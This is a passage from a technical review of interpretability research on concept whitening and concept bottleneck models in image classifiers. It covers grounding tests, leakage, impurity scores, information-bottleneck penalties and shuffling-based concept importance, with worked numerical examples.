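This is the best evidence of grounding in the original paper, because the test changes the pictures instead of only ranking them. But Chen and colleagues show a selection of top pictures and don't report how often the region fell on the named object. The test can also miss surroundings that fill much of the picture, because the square covers only about 2% of a picture 224 pixels wide. If an axis averaged its response over a sky that filled the frame, covering any one piece would lower the score by about 2%, and no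 region would stand out. A stronger test would cover only the whole airplane, then only the sky. MS COCO includes the object boxes needed for a rough version.

### Where concept bottleneck models get their answers

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested grounding more directly in concept bottleneck models trained on CUB, the standard collection of bird photographs. It used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg color", three saliency methods all missed the leg. These were training images in which the models had predicted the concepts correctly.

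The labels may explain this, because every training picture of a species in this version of CUB has the same concept labels. A network that recognises the species from any part of the bird can therefore give the right leg colour without using the leg. The problem appeared even when Margeloiu and colleagues trained the concept predictor separately from the species classifier. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a picture of a sparrow, where the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill highlighted similar regions.

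However, saliency maps are disputed evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, and Chen and colleagues object that such maps often highlight edges regardless of the class.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided this problem by changing the pictures. They used simple images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so that one shape gave no information about another. They then searched for the change outside a shape's region that would most alter the prediction for that shape. On average, these changes could move a prediction by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers, although all the networks classified every shape correctly. The effect was larger in deeper networks,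 even when the number of parameters stayed the same.

Such a search finds the worst possible change, which may never occur in a real picture. Raman and colleagues also tried a milder test, blacking out either the concept's own region or another concept's. The table shows the average change in the prediction.

| Pictures | Own region covered | Another concept's region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares, seven layers | 0.500 | 0.052 |
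| MS COCO, ten kinds of object | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

The network for triangles and squares mostly depends on the right region in this test, even though a search can fool it completely. The bird model hardly distinguishes between the two regions. Most bird attributes are absent from any given picture, and covering a part can't lower a prediction already near zero, so the averages might hide some dependence. But Raman and colleagues also looked at confident predictions of tail colour and tail shape alone, and even large masks over the tail changed these little. They think the model infers the tail from the rest of the bird, which it may have to do in training pictures where the tail is hidden.

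They also prove that correlated concepts make such inference possible. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has s clues of the form "if the head is black, the tail is black". If each clue is right at least 1 − α of the time and applies to at least a share β of pictures, a predictor that never uses the tail can have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

With five clues, each right 95% of the time and applying to half of the pictures, the bound is about 8%. The proof assumes the clues are independent, which real ones rarely are. It also shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it.

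Impurity scores, which measure how well one concept's unit predicts other concepts, do not detect this failure. The scores stayed low at every depth in Raman and colleagues' tests.

### When the data force the right features

Training data can also prevent the problem. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained bottleneck models on pictures of three playing cards, with each card as a concept and the poker hand as the answer. They varied which cards appeared together and measured how much of the positive relevance in a saliency map fell on the card that matched the concept. A map unrelated to the concept would have about a third of its positive relevance on that card.

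When the cards came from the full deck, at random or in many different hands, the right card usually received 70–80% of the relevance. A third version used only 11 cards in six fixed hands, and most of its concepts failed the test. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn from the labels which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and the model learned to use the right card for it.

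Concept accuracy was slightly higher with the fixed hands (99.99%) than with random cards (99.93%), so it did not reveal the problem. A purity test on pictures with the same fixed hands would not have revealed it either.

Furby and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays labelled with concepts such as "fracture" and "edema". With the original labels, the saliency maps differed between concepts and often fell partly inside areas radiologists had outlined. When they kept only x-rays with the most common combinations of concepts, the maps highlighted similar areas for every concept. Even in the best cases, slightly less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outlines. Some of the labels were wrong because software had extracted them from written reports.

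Furby and colleagues conclude that the data need accurate concept labels and varied combinations of concepts. Both are easier to achieve by labelling individual pictures than by labelling whole classes.

### What should carry over to concept whitening

None of these studies tested concept whitening, although Raman and colleagues cite it. Concept whitening should also need varied data, because this need doesn't depend on how a network learns its concepts. If airplanes and sky always appeared together, neither a bottleneck model nor an alignment step could separate the two.

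Varied data may not be enough, though. For a single concept in a frozen network, the axis ranks pictures as a least-squares probe would, so we can calculate how much it relies on sky. Suppose that 1% of the scene photographs show an airplane, always with sky, and 40% show sky. The layer has an exact feature for sky and a noisy feature for airplane shapes, which rises by 1 when an airplane is present. If the noise has variance v, the best weight on sky is 2.56v times the weight on shape.

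With no noise, the axis gives sky no weight, because many skies are empty and sky alone is therefore poor evidence of an airplane. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, an empty sky adds a tenth as much to the score as an airplane's shape does. At 0.5 it adds 64% as much, and at 1, 2.6 times as much. An axis therefore relies on surroundings when its layer measures the object poorly, which fits the stand-ins at layer 2 and the better results at layer 16.

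The amounts measured for bottleneck models should not carry over to concept whitening. Bottleneck models train their earlier layers to predict the concept labels, so those layers can learn new shortcuts. The alignment step in concept whitening leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so an axis can only combine features already learned for the main task. This may reduce shortcuts, but the layers may also never develop a precise feature for the object. Scene classification in particular rewards features for sky, water and grass.

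The concept examples also differ, because Chen and colleagues labelled individual crops, which avoids the problem with species labels in CUB. Cropping removes much of the background, but a rectangular box around an airplane still contains sky, and the alignment objective treats every region inside the box alike. Even with cropped body parts, Barton and colleagues found green leaves among the top pictures for "green nape". Repeating the playing-card experiment with a concept whitening layer would directly test whether a unit responds to the concept or its surroundings, since the correct region for every concept is known exactly.

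### Using masks to place each axis

Cropping is often impossible in medicine, where one picture may show several signs of disease and the labels rarely include their positions. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Hou, Xu and Chen, 2024) therefore estimates the relevant regions from labels for whole pictures.

They first train a separate network to classify the concepts. For concept k, its final layer has a weight w_d for each unit d. If z_d(i, j) is that unit's activation at position (i, j), the concept's activation map is

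M_k(i, j) = Σ_d w_d z_d(i, j).

The map has high values where the picture contains what this classifier uses to recognise the concept. Hou and colleagues rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and make a mask that keeps only positions above a threshold, normally 0.5. When they align the axes, they set the whitened activations outside the mask to zero and average the result over all positions. The rest is ordinary concept whitening. The masks affect only the rotation, and the diagnosis still uses the whole picture.

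The tests of the method used two collections. Derm7pt supplied 827 close-up pictures of skin lesions, each either a harmless mole or a melanoma, and 12 concepts such as irregular streaks. SkinCon has 3,230 pictures of skin diseases, and the tests used 22 of its concepts. The table shows how well each network diagnosed the disease, in percent.

| Network | Derm7pt, AUC | Derm7pt, accuracy | SkinCon, AUC | SkinCon, accuracy |
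|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 89.48 | 84.48 | 80.85 | 78.85 |
| Concept whitening | 86.50 | 83.85 | 79.49 | 78.28 |
| Concept-Attention Whitening | 88.60 | 84.79 | 80.47 | 79.00 |

The masks recover most of the AUC that plain concept whitening loses. The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much, since the Derm7pt test set has about 124 pictures and a single picture changes accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The named axes had an average purity of 77.4% on Derm7pt and 78.1% on SkinCon, higher than plain concept whitening, concept vectors or the best single filters achieved.

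Hou and colleagues replaced their masks with simpler ones to find out how much the choice of region matters. The diagnosis figures match those for Derm7pt.

| Regions used to place the axes | Diagnosis AUC | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 86.96 | 74.79 |
| Centre of the picture, fading outwards | 87.16 | 74.92 |
| Random map | 87.78 | 75.93 |
| Whole lesion | 87.94 | 75.55 |
| Concept map without a threshold | 88.13 | 76.23 |
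| Concept mask | 88.60 | 77.40 |

The concept mask raises purity by 2.6 points over the whole picture, but a random map raises it by 1.1, so at most about 1.5 points can come from finding the right region. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, which makes such a small difference hard to judge. Hou and colleagues suggest that random maps act as data augmentation by adding variation to the training examples. Restricting the axes to the lesion, which removes the surrounding skin, gave no higher purity than random maps.

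Changing the threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 made little difference, and purity stayed above 77%. Purity was 76.03% at a threshold of 1.0, but the published rule would leave an empty mask at that threshold because no rescaled value exceeds 1. Hou and colleagues may have kept the single highest position in that case.

Purity also can't show whether the masks improve grounding. The classifier that produces the masks is trained on labels for whole pictures, so it can learn the same shortcuts as a bottleneck model. If an airplane classifier relied on sky, its mask would keep the sky and remove the airplane, and the new axis would be worse grounded than one found using the whole picture. Hou and colleagues show an example of highlighted regions, but they don't compare the masks or the finished axes with regions outlined by dermatologists.

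### Whitening and spurious correlations

Whitening itself might reduce reliance on surroundings. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues studied this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (September 2026). A spurious correlation holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere, like the one between airplanes and sky.

Their argument concerns linear classifiers that favour small weights. If a feature varies a lot, a small weight on it is enough to separate the classes, so such a classifier prefers it to a feature that varies little. Let v_k be the classifier's weight on direction k after whitening, and λ_k that direction's variance before whitening. Fitting the classifier to the original data penalises

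Σ_k v_k²/λ_k,

which makes directions with a large variance cheap to use. Whitening first sets every variance to 1 and removes the preference. This helps if the spurious features are the ones with large variances.

Holstege and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds, an image dataset where waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 1,125 training pictures of waterbirds have a land background. They trained a ResNet50 on the task, then fitted a linear classifier to the activations of its last hidden layer, with a penalty on large weights. For the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over the original activations and by 23.6 points over activations that had only been scaled to equal variance, which is close to what batch normalization does. Whitening also helped in classifying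 hair colour, where gender was the spurious cue, but made no significant difference in a language task where the cue was a negation word. Negation may not be a high-variance feature, and it may also be relevant to the answer.

Their theoretical result also depends on the features having little noise, which matters for concept whitening. It describes artificial data with one genuine feature, one spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many features of pure noise. When the noise in the genuine and spurious features has a standard deviation of 0.1, the whitened classifier gives the genuine feature a weight of 0.97 and the spurious one 0.02, with both on the same scale. If the standard deviation rises to 1, the formula gives 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening therefore doesn't stop a classifier from using a spurious feature that adds information to a noisy genuine one.

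These are the same weights that ordinary least squares would give with unlimited data, and least squares does not favor high-variance features. An axis placed by concept whitening should not favor them either when it behaves like a least-squares probe, so it may rely less on sky than a concept vector fitted with a penalty on large weights. It would still rely on sky at layer 2, where there is no good feature for airplanes.

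Holstege and colleagues mention concept whitening only as related work, and caution that their conclusions may not extend to nonlinear models. A concept whitening layer sits inside a nonlinear network whose other layers keep training, so their conclusions can't be used to predict how the whole network will respond to backgrounds.

Concept whitening's approximation may also weaken the benefit of whitening, because it stops after five steps, which leaves low-variance directions only partly whitened. If sky varies a lot in that layer and airplane shapes vary little, the airplane axis keeps some of the bias toward sky that full whitening would remove.

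## Whether information about a concept stays in its own unit

A layer can also represent airplanes outside its "airplane" unit, even when that unit is pure and well-grounded. Duke University's 2020 announcement in Duke Today, *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’*, credits concept whitening with "having only one neuron control the information about one concept at a time". In their paper, Chen and colleagues claim only that pure axes make it possible to concentrate a concept's signal on its own axis.

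Rudin, Chen and their co-authors later wrote the idea as an equation in a survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). For a concept c, a unit n and a layer l, they ask for

Signal(c, n) = Signal(c, l),

so that everything the layer carries about the concept passes through one unit. They add that concept whitening "can fully disentangle the latent space with respect to a few pre-defined concepts".

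They define "signal" only as a kind of similarity, and whether the claim is true depends on what the word means. Concept whitening comes close to meeting the claim under ideal conditions if "signal" means what a linear classifier can extract from the layer, but the method does not guarantee it if "signal" means everything that later layers could extract.

### What a linear classifier can find in the other units

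In a frozen network with exact whitening, one vector for each picture, and a single named concept whose examples are a random sample of the pictures that show it, the best axis points exactly at the concept's whitened mean m. Any other axis r is perpendicular to m, so the concept's examples average rᵀm = 0 on it. All pictures together also average 0 on r, so the pictures without the concept do too.

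A linear classifier that reads only the other axes gains nothing from them. It computes a weighted sum, and that sum has the same average for pictures with and without airplanes. Squared error and the usual classification loss are both convex functions of the sum, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing every picture's sum with the average can't raise the loss. The classifier might as well ignore the picture and always predict the overall share of airplanes. (A ranking test might still find something. If nine in ten airplane pictures scored 1 on some other axis, the tenth scored −9 and all other pictures scored 0, the averages would be equal but the AUC would be 0.9.)

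The guarantee weakens once the axis points slightly away from the concept's mean. If we measure linear information by how much of the label's variance a least-squares fit can explain, the fraction on the concept's own axis is cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the axis and the mean. In the earlier layer with two named concepts, φ was 11°, so each concept had 96% of its linear information on its own axis and 4% on the other. Using cropped objects to place the axes can widen the angle. If the mean of the scene photographs with airplanes lay 30° from the axis found with crops, 25% of the linear information about airplanes would be on other axes.

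With more named concepts, the small shares of each concept's information held by other axes add up. In ResNet18's 16th layer, the ratio that measures how close two concepts are averaged 0.35 over seven concepts. If the whitened means of all seven had the same length and a cosine of exactly 0.35 with one another, the best perpendicular axes would each hold 89% of their own concept's linear information, and the other six axes would together hold the remaining 11%.

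Even 11% of a strong signal can be a lot. Suppose the "airplane" axis separates airplanes from ordinary scenes with an AUC of 0.993, the value Chen and colleagues measured on crops, and the scores are normally distributed as before. A classifier that used only the other six named axes would have an AUC of about 0.81. Some of that would come from what all close-up crops have in common, not from anything specific to airplanes.

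### Uncorrelated units can share information

Whitening removes only linear relationships between units, but later layers aren't linear classifiers and can use nonlinear ones. For example, if one unit's activation z follows a standard normal distribution and a second unit's activation is (z² − 1)/√2, the second also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because z² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Their covariance is proportional to E[z³] − E[z], which is zero because the distribution of z is symmetric about zero. The two units are therefore white, yet z determines the second activation exactly. Zero correlation would imply independence if the activations of all units were jointly normal, but the activations of trained networks need not be.

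The same thing can happen with a concept. A free unit could represent which way an airplane faces, with a positive value for left, a negative value for right and 0 if there is no airplane. If half of the airplanes face each way, the unit's activation averages 0 both on pictures with airplanes and on pictures without them. It is therefore uncorrelated with a perfect "airplane" unit, and nothing in the alignment step would turn the "airplane" axis towards it. But its activation differs from 0 exactly when the picture shows an airplane.

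The network can easily use this. In a ResNet, the first normalization layer of each block feeds into a ReLU, which sets negative values to 0. After the ReLU, the free unit is positive for airplanes that face left and 0 for everything else, so even a linear classifier could use it to identify half of all airplanes with no false positives.

Whitening also measures the correlation between units only within the same region, so a unit that responds to a small airplane and one that responds to its shadow in the region below can be almost uncorrelated. The next convolution usually covers a 3 by 3 block of regions and can use both signals.

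Chen and colleagues measured near-zero correlations between axes, far below those in an ordinary normalization layer. This is good evidence that the whitening works, but the correlations can't reveal any of these cases. A direct test would be to train a nonlinear classifier to predict "airplane" from the feature maps of every unit except the "airplane" unit.

### The path around the layer

Even perfect containment within the layer wouldn't prevent information from going around it. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block computes

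output = ReLU(F(x) + x),

where x is the block's input and F is a short stack of convolutions and normalization layers. The "+ x" is a skip connection, which carries the input past the stack. In the three ResNet18 blocks that change the size of the feature maps, the skip connection includes a small convolution of its own, but it still goes around F.

ResNet18 has one convolutional layer, then eight blocks of two convolutional layers each, usually numbered 2 to 17, and a final layer that computes the class scores. Chen and colleagues tested concept whitening in the even-numbered layers, which are the first layers of the eight blocks. Each of these layers is inside F, so x bypasses it.

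With concept whitening in the 16th layer, for instance, the last block adds the previous block's output to the output of F. If the previous block's output contains information about airplanes, the final layer receives it without any of it passing through the "airplane" unit. This network therefore can't match the survey's ideal latent space, in which all information about lamps up to that point in the network "travels through that concept's corresponding neuron".

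The problem depends on the architecture. VGG16 has no skip connections, so everything its later layers receive passes through the whitened layer. DenseNet161 has more bypasses than a ResNet, because each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. In a ResNet, one could whiten the sum F(x) + x instead of a layer inside F. Nothing would then bypass the whitened layer, but its free units could still carry information about airplanes.

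### Measuring misplaced information

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, introduced two scores for measuring information about a concept that lies outside its own unit. One of them, the oracle impurity score, compares how well each unit predicts other concepts with how well the true labels of the unit's own concept predict them.

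To compute the score for k concepts, one trains a small neural network for every pair of concepts i and j. Its only input is the activation of unit i, and its task is to predict whether the picture shows concept j. The AUCs on held-out pictures fill a k by k table. One then repeats the procedure with the true label of concept i in place of the unit's activation, which gives an "oracle" table. The score is

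(2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the two tables).

A score of 0 means that the tables are identical, and the highest possible score is 1.

Suppose that "airplane" and "bed" are independent. Each concept's true labels then predict that concept with an AUC of 1 and the other with an AUC of 0.5. If the "airplane" unit reaches 0.95 for airplanes and 0.70 for beds, and the "bed" unit reaches 0.90 for beds and 0.60 for airplanes, the differences from the true labels' AUCs are 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Their squares add up to 0.0625, so the score is 0.25.

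The score also rises when units represent their own concepts poorly. With five independent concepts, five units of pure noise would score 0.45, although they contain no information. A high oracle score can therefore mean misplaced information, missing information or both.

The niche impurity score measures whether information about a concept is spread over many units. For each concept, the units whose absolute correlation with the concept's label is above a threshold form its "niche". A classifier then predicts the concept using only the units outside the niche. The score is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the units outside the niches predict the concepts no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that they predict every concept perfectly.

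The niche score is closer to a direct test of whether information about a concept stays in its own unit, but it has a flaw when units are noisy. An "airplane" unit that has a correlation of 0.7 with its label falls outside its own niche at every threshold above 0.7. If that unit predicts airplanes with an AUC of 0.95 and no other unit contains any information about them, the niche score for "airplane" would still be about 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.64.

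Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on artificial units for five moderately correlated concepts. In the pure version, a unit took a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slices, and the slice a value fell in encoded which of the other four concepts were present. An impure unit's value was still close to 1 or 0, like that of a confident detector of its own concept, but the exact value showed which of the five concepts were present.

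| Measure | Pure units | Impure units |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity score (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity score (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The last two measures come from earlier research on disentanglement, which tries to give each independent factor in the data its own coordinate. They barely detected the hidden code. The pure units have a niche score well above 50% at least partly because the concepts are correlated, so even the true labels of four concepts help to predict the fifth. The niche score, unlike the oracle score, does not correct for this.

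### How concept whitening scored

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then compared concept whitening with other methods on a small table of artificial data and two collections of computer-generated pictures. The dSprites pictures show flat shapes and have five concepts, and the 3dshapes pictures show solid objects and have six. For the pictures, the researchers used networks with four convolutional layers, applied concept whitening in the last one, and mentioned no skip connections.

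On the oracle score, concept whitening was about as impure as methods that learn without concept labels, or more so. Concept bottleneck models did best on both scores. On the niche score, the methods trained with concept labels, including concept whitening, did better than the disentanglement methods.

In these tests, the models trained to classify concepts kept information about each concept in its own unit better than the model that decorrelated its units did. Chen and colleagues had criticised bottleneck models on this point. In slides for a talk on concept whitening, they objected that those models "didn't disentangle", and according to the survey, a network could classify every concept correctly while the activations of its concept units remained correlated.

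The comparison is not entirely fair to concept whitening. Two of the five dSprites concepts describe the shape's position, such as which half of the picture it is in. The researchers reduced each concept whitening feature map to a single pooled score, which largely discards position. The bottleneck model had fully connected layers before its concept units, so it could use position. If the two position units were at chance and everything else were perfect, the oracle score would be 0.28, higher than that of the deliberately impure units. The loss of position wouldn't explain a poor result on 3dshapes, where the concepts are about colour, size, shape and orientation.

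Correlation between concepts is another possible explanation. Whitening makes the "airplane" axis predict sky less well than the true label does, which also worsens the oracle score. But the methods ranked in the same order when the concepts were independent, so this can't be the main reason.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more impurity when they used whole feature maps from concept whitening instead of pooled scores. Later layers receive the whole maps, so the pooled result probably understates how much misplaced information the rest of the network can use.

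### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Bottleneck models have a different problem, because the part that computes the answer receives only the concept predictions. Useful information about anything not on the list of concepts is lost unless those predictions also encode it. Suppose a bird classifier has a unit for "blue wings" but none for the shape of the tail. For birds with blue wings, the unit could output 0.97 if the tail is forked and 0.99 if it is square. A person would read both values as "blue wings", but the next part of the network can use the difference to distinguish the tails.

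If both parts of the model train together, the loss on the final answer directly rewards such a code. Training the concept predictor separately removes this reward, but extra information can still get in by accident.

A model's accuracy at predicting concepts doesn't reveal leakage, which is when a concept's unit also carries other information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two identical bottleneck models on dSprites, but for one they gave 75% of the training pictures a background shade that depended on the answer. On the original pictures, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the one trained with shaded backgrounds was much worse at predicting the final answer, even though the true concepts fully determine it. Its impurity scores were also clearly higher. The researchers conclude that its concept units had come to encode the background as well, and that the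 second part of the model relied on it.

Leakage also undermines corrections by a person. When the researchers replaced randomly chosen concept predictions with the correct values, accuracy rose in a bottleneck model whose units were limited to values between 0 and 1. The same corrections lowered accuracy in a model with unbounded units, which had similar concept accuracy but higher impurity scores. Overwriting a unit corrects its concept but also erases any other information the unit carried.

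Concept whitening removes much of the pressure to leak, because information without a named concept can go to the free units, which the survey describes as "unconstrained neurons to handle residual information". In the skin-lesion network, for example, an important free axis seems to represent the lesion's border. But nothing keeps information about the named concepts out of the free units. Barton and colleagues, including Rudin, retreated considerably from "fully disentangle" in 2026, when they wrote that the network "can entangle them arbitrarily" and that plain concept whitening is prone to "cross-concept leakage", especially in early layers.

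### Penalising extra information

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to reduce leakage by limiting how much the concept units reveal about the picture. Their measure is mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With X for the picture, Z for the latent representation before the concepts, C for the concept predictions and Y for the answer, they maximise

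I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C).

The first two terms reward concept predictions that are well supported by the latent representation and useful for the answer. The last term penalises all the information the predictions carry about the picture, with a weight β that the researchers set to 0.5. In the blue-wings example, a code for the tail's shape adds to I(X; C), so the model should keep it only if it helps the answer enough to outweigh the penalty.

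They added the penalty to several kinds of bottleneck model and measured both impurity scores on the CUB bird photographs. "Hard" models pass on a yes or no for each concept instead of a graded value. ProbCBM predicts a probability distribution for each concept, IntCEM represents each concept by a vector and is trained to respond to a person's corrections, and AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another. The table shows results for the version of the penalty that estimates I(X; C) directly. All values are percentages, and lower is better.

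| Model | Oracle score | Oracle score with penalty | Niche score | Niche score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, parts trained together | 4.31 | 2.56 | 65.03 | 59.52 |
| Hard, parts trained separately | 3.77 | 3.69 | 65.15 | 64.89 |
| ProbCBM | 4.30 | 2.57 | 64.22 | 59.81 |
| IntCEM | 8.74 | 6.07 | 75.41 | 71.28 |
| AR-CBM | 3.90 | 2.72 | 62.30 | 59.96 |

The table leaves out the ordinary soft bottleneck model whose parts are trained together. That model's published scores without the penalty, 4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31, are identical to those of the artificial pure units in the 2023 study. The match looks like a copying error.

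The penalty lowered the oracle score by about 30–40% in four of the five models. It made almost no difference to the model with separately trained parts, as one would expect if joint training causes most of the leakage. Concept accuracy was between 95.0% and 96.2% in all ten cases, so it did not reflect the differences in impurity.

Galliamov and colleagues also removed the half of the concepts most useful for predicting the answer. Without the penalty, this raised the oracle scores to between 14.2% and 20.9%. The penalty again lowered them, by about three percentage points in most models. A model with fewer useful concepts gains more from encoding extra information in the ones that remain. But the score of the separately trained model also rose almost fourfold, from 3.77% to 14.27%, even though its training did not reward the concept predictor for doing this. Part of the increase may therefore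 reflect which concepts were left.

It is less clear why the penalty works. The separately trained model gained the most accuracy on the final answer, from 64.4% to 69.1%, with hardly any change in impurity, so less leakage can't be the reason for that gain. Galliamov and colleagues also tried six values of β and found no clear pattern. When they estimated the mutual information itself, some ordinary bottleneck models retained less information about the picture than the versions with the penalty, which is the opposite of what the penalty should do. They suggest that ordinary models compress too much and throw away useful features along with the noise.

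Applying the same penalty to the named units of a concept whitening layer would not penalize the more likely failure, which is that information about airplanes ends up in a free unit or a skip connection. Such information adds nothing to what can be learned about the picture from the named units. To keep it in the airplane unit, a penalty would have to limit what can be learned about airplanes from the free units and the skip connection. It would also have to train the earlier layers, which the alignment step does not do.

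## Whether the network uses the unit as its name suggests

An "airplane" unit may have no effect on the answer even if it is pure, well-grounded and the layer's only source of information about airplanes, because the classification loss gives it weight only if it helps to classify scenes. Testing whether later layers use the unit requires changing its values and checking whether the answers change.

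### Shuffling the values of one axis

Chen and colleagues do this by shuffling. They run the test pictures through the network up to the concept whitening layer, give each picture the value that another randomly chosen picture had on axis j, and let the later layers finish the computation. The concept importance of the axis is

CI_j = e_switch / e_orig,

where e_orig is the network's loss with the original values and e_switch is its loss after the shuffle. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling made no difference to the loss. If the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio is 2.5.

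The loss can cover all classes or just one. To measure how much "airplane" matters for "airfield", Chen and colleagues score the network's probability for "airfield" as a yes-or-no prediction, giving airfields and all other scenes equal total weight.

They applied this test to a ResNet18 scene classifier with concept whitening in the 16th layer. The "airplane" axis had a much higher ratio than the other named axes for "airfield", but a ratio close to 1 for "bedroom". In general, the axis with an obvious connection to a class mattered for that class, and unrelated axes did not. This is good evidence that the later layers of that network depend selectively on the named axes.

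The ratios can rank axes for one class, but they are a poor way to compare classes. For example, if shuffling raises one class's loss from 0.1 to 0.3 and another's from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratios are 3 and 1.5, although both losses rose by 0.2.

### The skin-lesion network

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a medical task. They trained a ResNet18 on 80% of 9,058 pictures of skin lesions from the ISIC archive to predict whether a lesion was malignant. The concepts were "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm", which they chose because the archive records both.

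On the remaining pictures, the network with concept whitening had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on malignant and harmless lesions) of 72.26%, averaged over different positions of the layer, compared with 71.65% for a standard ResNet18. Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening acted as a regularizer, because the standard network's units were very strongly correlated on these similar-looking pictures. But with about 1,800 test pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly one percentage point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

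With the layer in the 16th position, "age under 20" had an importance of about 1.0. "Size at least 10 mm" was near the third quartile of the layer's 512 axes, so roughly 128 axes mattered more. The purity results might have suggested that age would matter more than size, because concept whitening had beaten the other methods only on age.

The most important axis was number 76, which had no assigned concept. Chen and colleagues applied their covering test to the ten pictures that most activated it. The parts of the pictures that the axis depended on lay along the lesion's border more consistently than those for the six other axes shown. Doctors use irregular borders as a warning sign of melanoma, so Chen and colleagues propose having a physician label them and giving them their own axis.

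This is a sensible way to find a candidate concept, but "border" is only a guess about axis 76. The archive has no labels for irregular borders, so nobody could measure how well the axis detects them. The axis also had the highest measured importance of 512 axes, and the measurements were noisy, so its true importance is probably somewhat lower.

### What the ratio leaves open

A high ratio shows that the output depends on the axis, but not that the network uses the axis to detect airplanes. If the "airplane" axis responded to open sky, shuffling its values would still make the network worse at recognising airfields, because airfields have a lot of sky. The ratio also doesn't show whether high values on the axis count for or against "airfield".

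For a single scene class, shuffling mostly tests the effect of removing evidence, and very little of the effect of adding it to other scenes. Only 1 in 365 test pictures is an airfield, so 99.7% of the airfields receive their "airplane" value from another kind of scene, while only about 0.3% of the other scenes, such as bedrooms, receive one from an airfield.

Some of the added loss may come from combinations that no real picture produces, such as a bedroom's activations with an airfield's "airplane" value. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, warn about a similar problem when researchers remove a unit by fixing its value. Fixing it at a value it rarely takes could disrupt the network drastically, whatever the unit represents. In their networks, even fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them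 at zero.

A low ratio is ambiguous too, because other units may carry the same information. Suppose two units both detect airplanes perfectly, and the network recognises an airfield whenever either one detects an airplane. Shuffling one unit doesn't change the prediction, so each has an importance of 1, although shuffling both would ruin the prediction. Whitening doesn't prevent this overlap, since uncorrelated units can still share information.

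Chen and colleagues write that their method gives an intuition for how a network learns concepts, "or whether it needs them at all". The skin-lesion result shows that the network can do without the "age under 20" axis. It doesn't show whether the network needs the concept of age, because the network may still use signs of age that appear on the other 511 axes.

### Whether naming the axes changes the computation

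Whether the rotation changes what the network computes, or only how people describe it, depends on the operation that comes next.

In a layer with two whitened units, the "airplane" axis might be q₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and the free axis q₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). A picture with whitened activations (2, 1) would then score 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2 on the "airplane" axis and −0.8·2 + 0.6·1 = −1 on the free axis.

Suppose first that the next operation is linear, and that before the rotation it computed an "airfield" score from the first unit alone, with weights (1, 0). The picture's score was 2. After the rotation, the weights (0.6, −0.8) give 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2 again. This works for every picture. If a holds the old weights and x the whitened activations, the new weights are Qᵀa, and

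(Qᵀa)ᵀ(Qᵀx) = aᵀQQᵀx = aᵀx.

A convolution can absorb the rotation in the same way, because the layer applies the same Q to every region. Naming the axes therefore doesn't change which functions the network can compute. A penalty on squared weights doesn't favour either version, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1² + 0².

The rotation does change concept importance, however. Before the rotation, shuffling the first unit altered the "airfield" score and shuffling the second had no effect. After it, shuffling a unit changes the score by an average squared amount proportional to the unit's squared weight, so "airplane" accounts for 36% of the total and the free axis for 64%. In this case, importance measures how steeply an unchanged function rises or falls along the direction the user picked. The directional derivative that TCAV uses can measure the same slope in an ordinary network, and here it is 0.6.

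If a ReLU directly follows the rotation, the first picture's scores (2, −1) become (2, 0). A second picture with whitened activations (3.6, −0.2) has scores (2, −3), which also become (2, 0), so later layers receive the same values for both pictures. Without the rotation, the ReLU would have produced (2, 1) and (3.6, 0), which are easy to distinguish.

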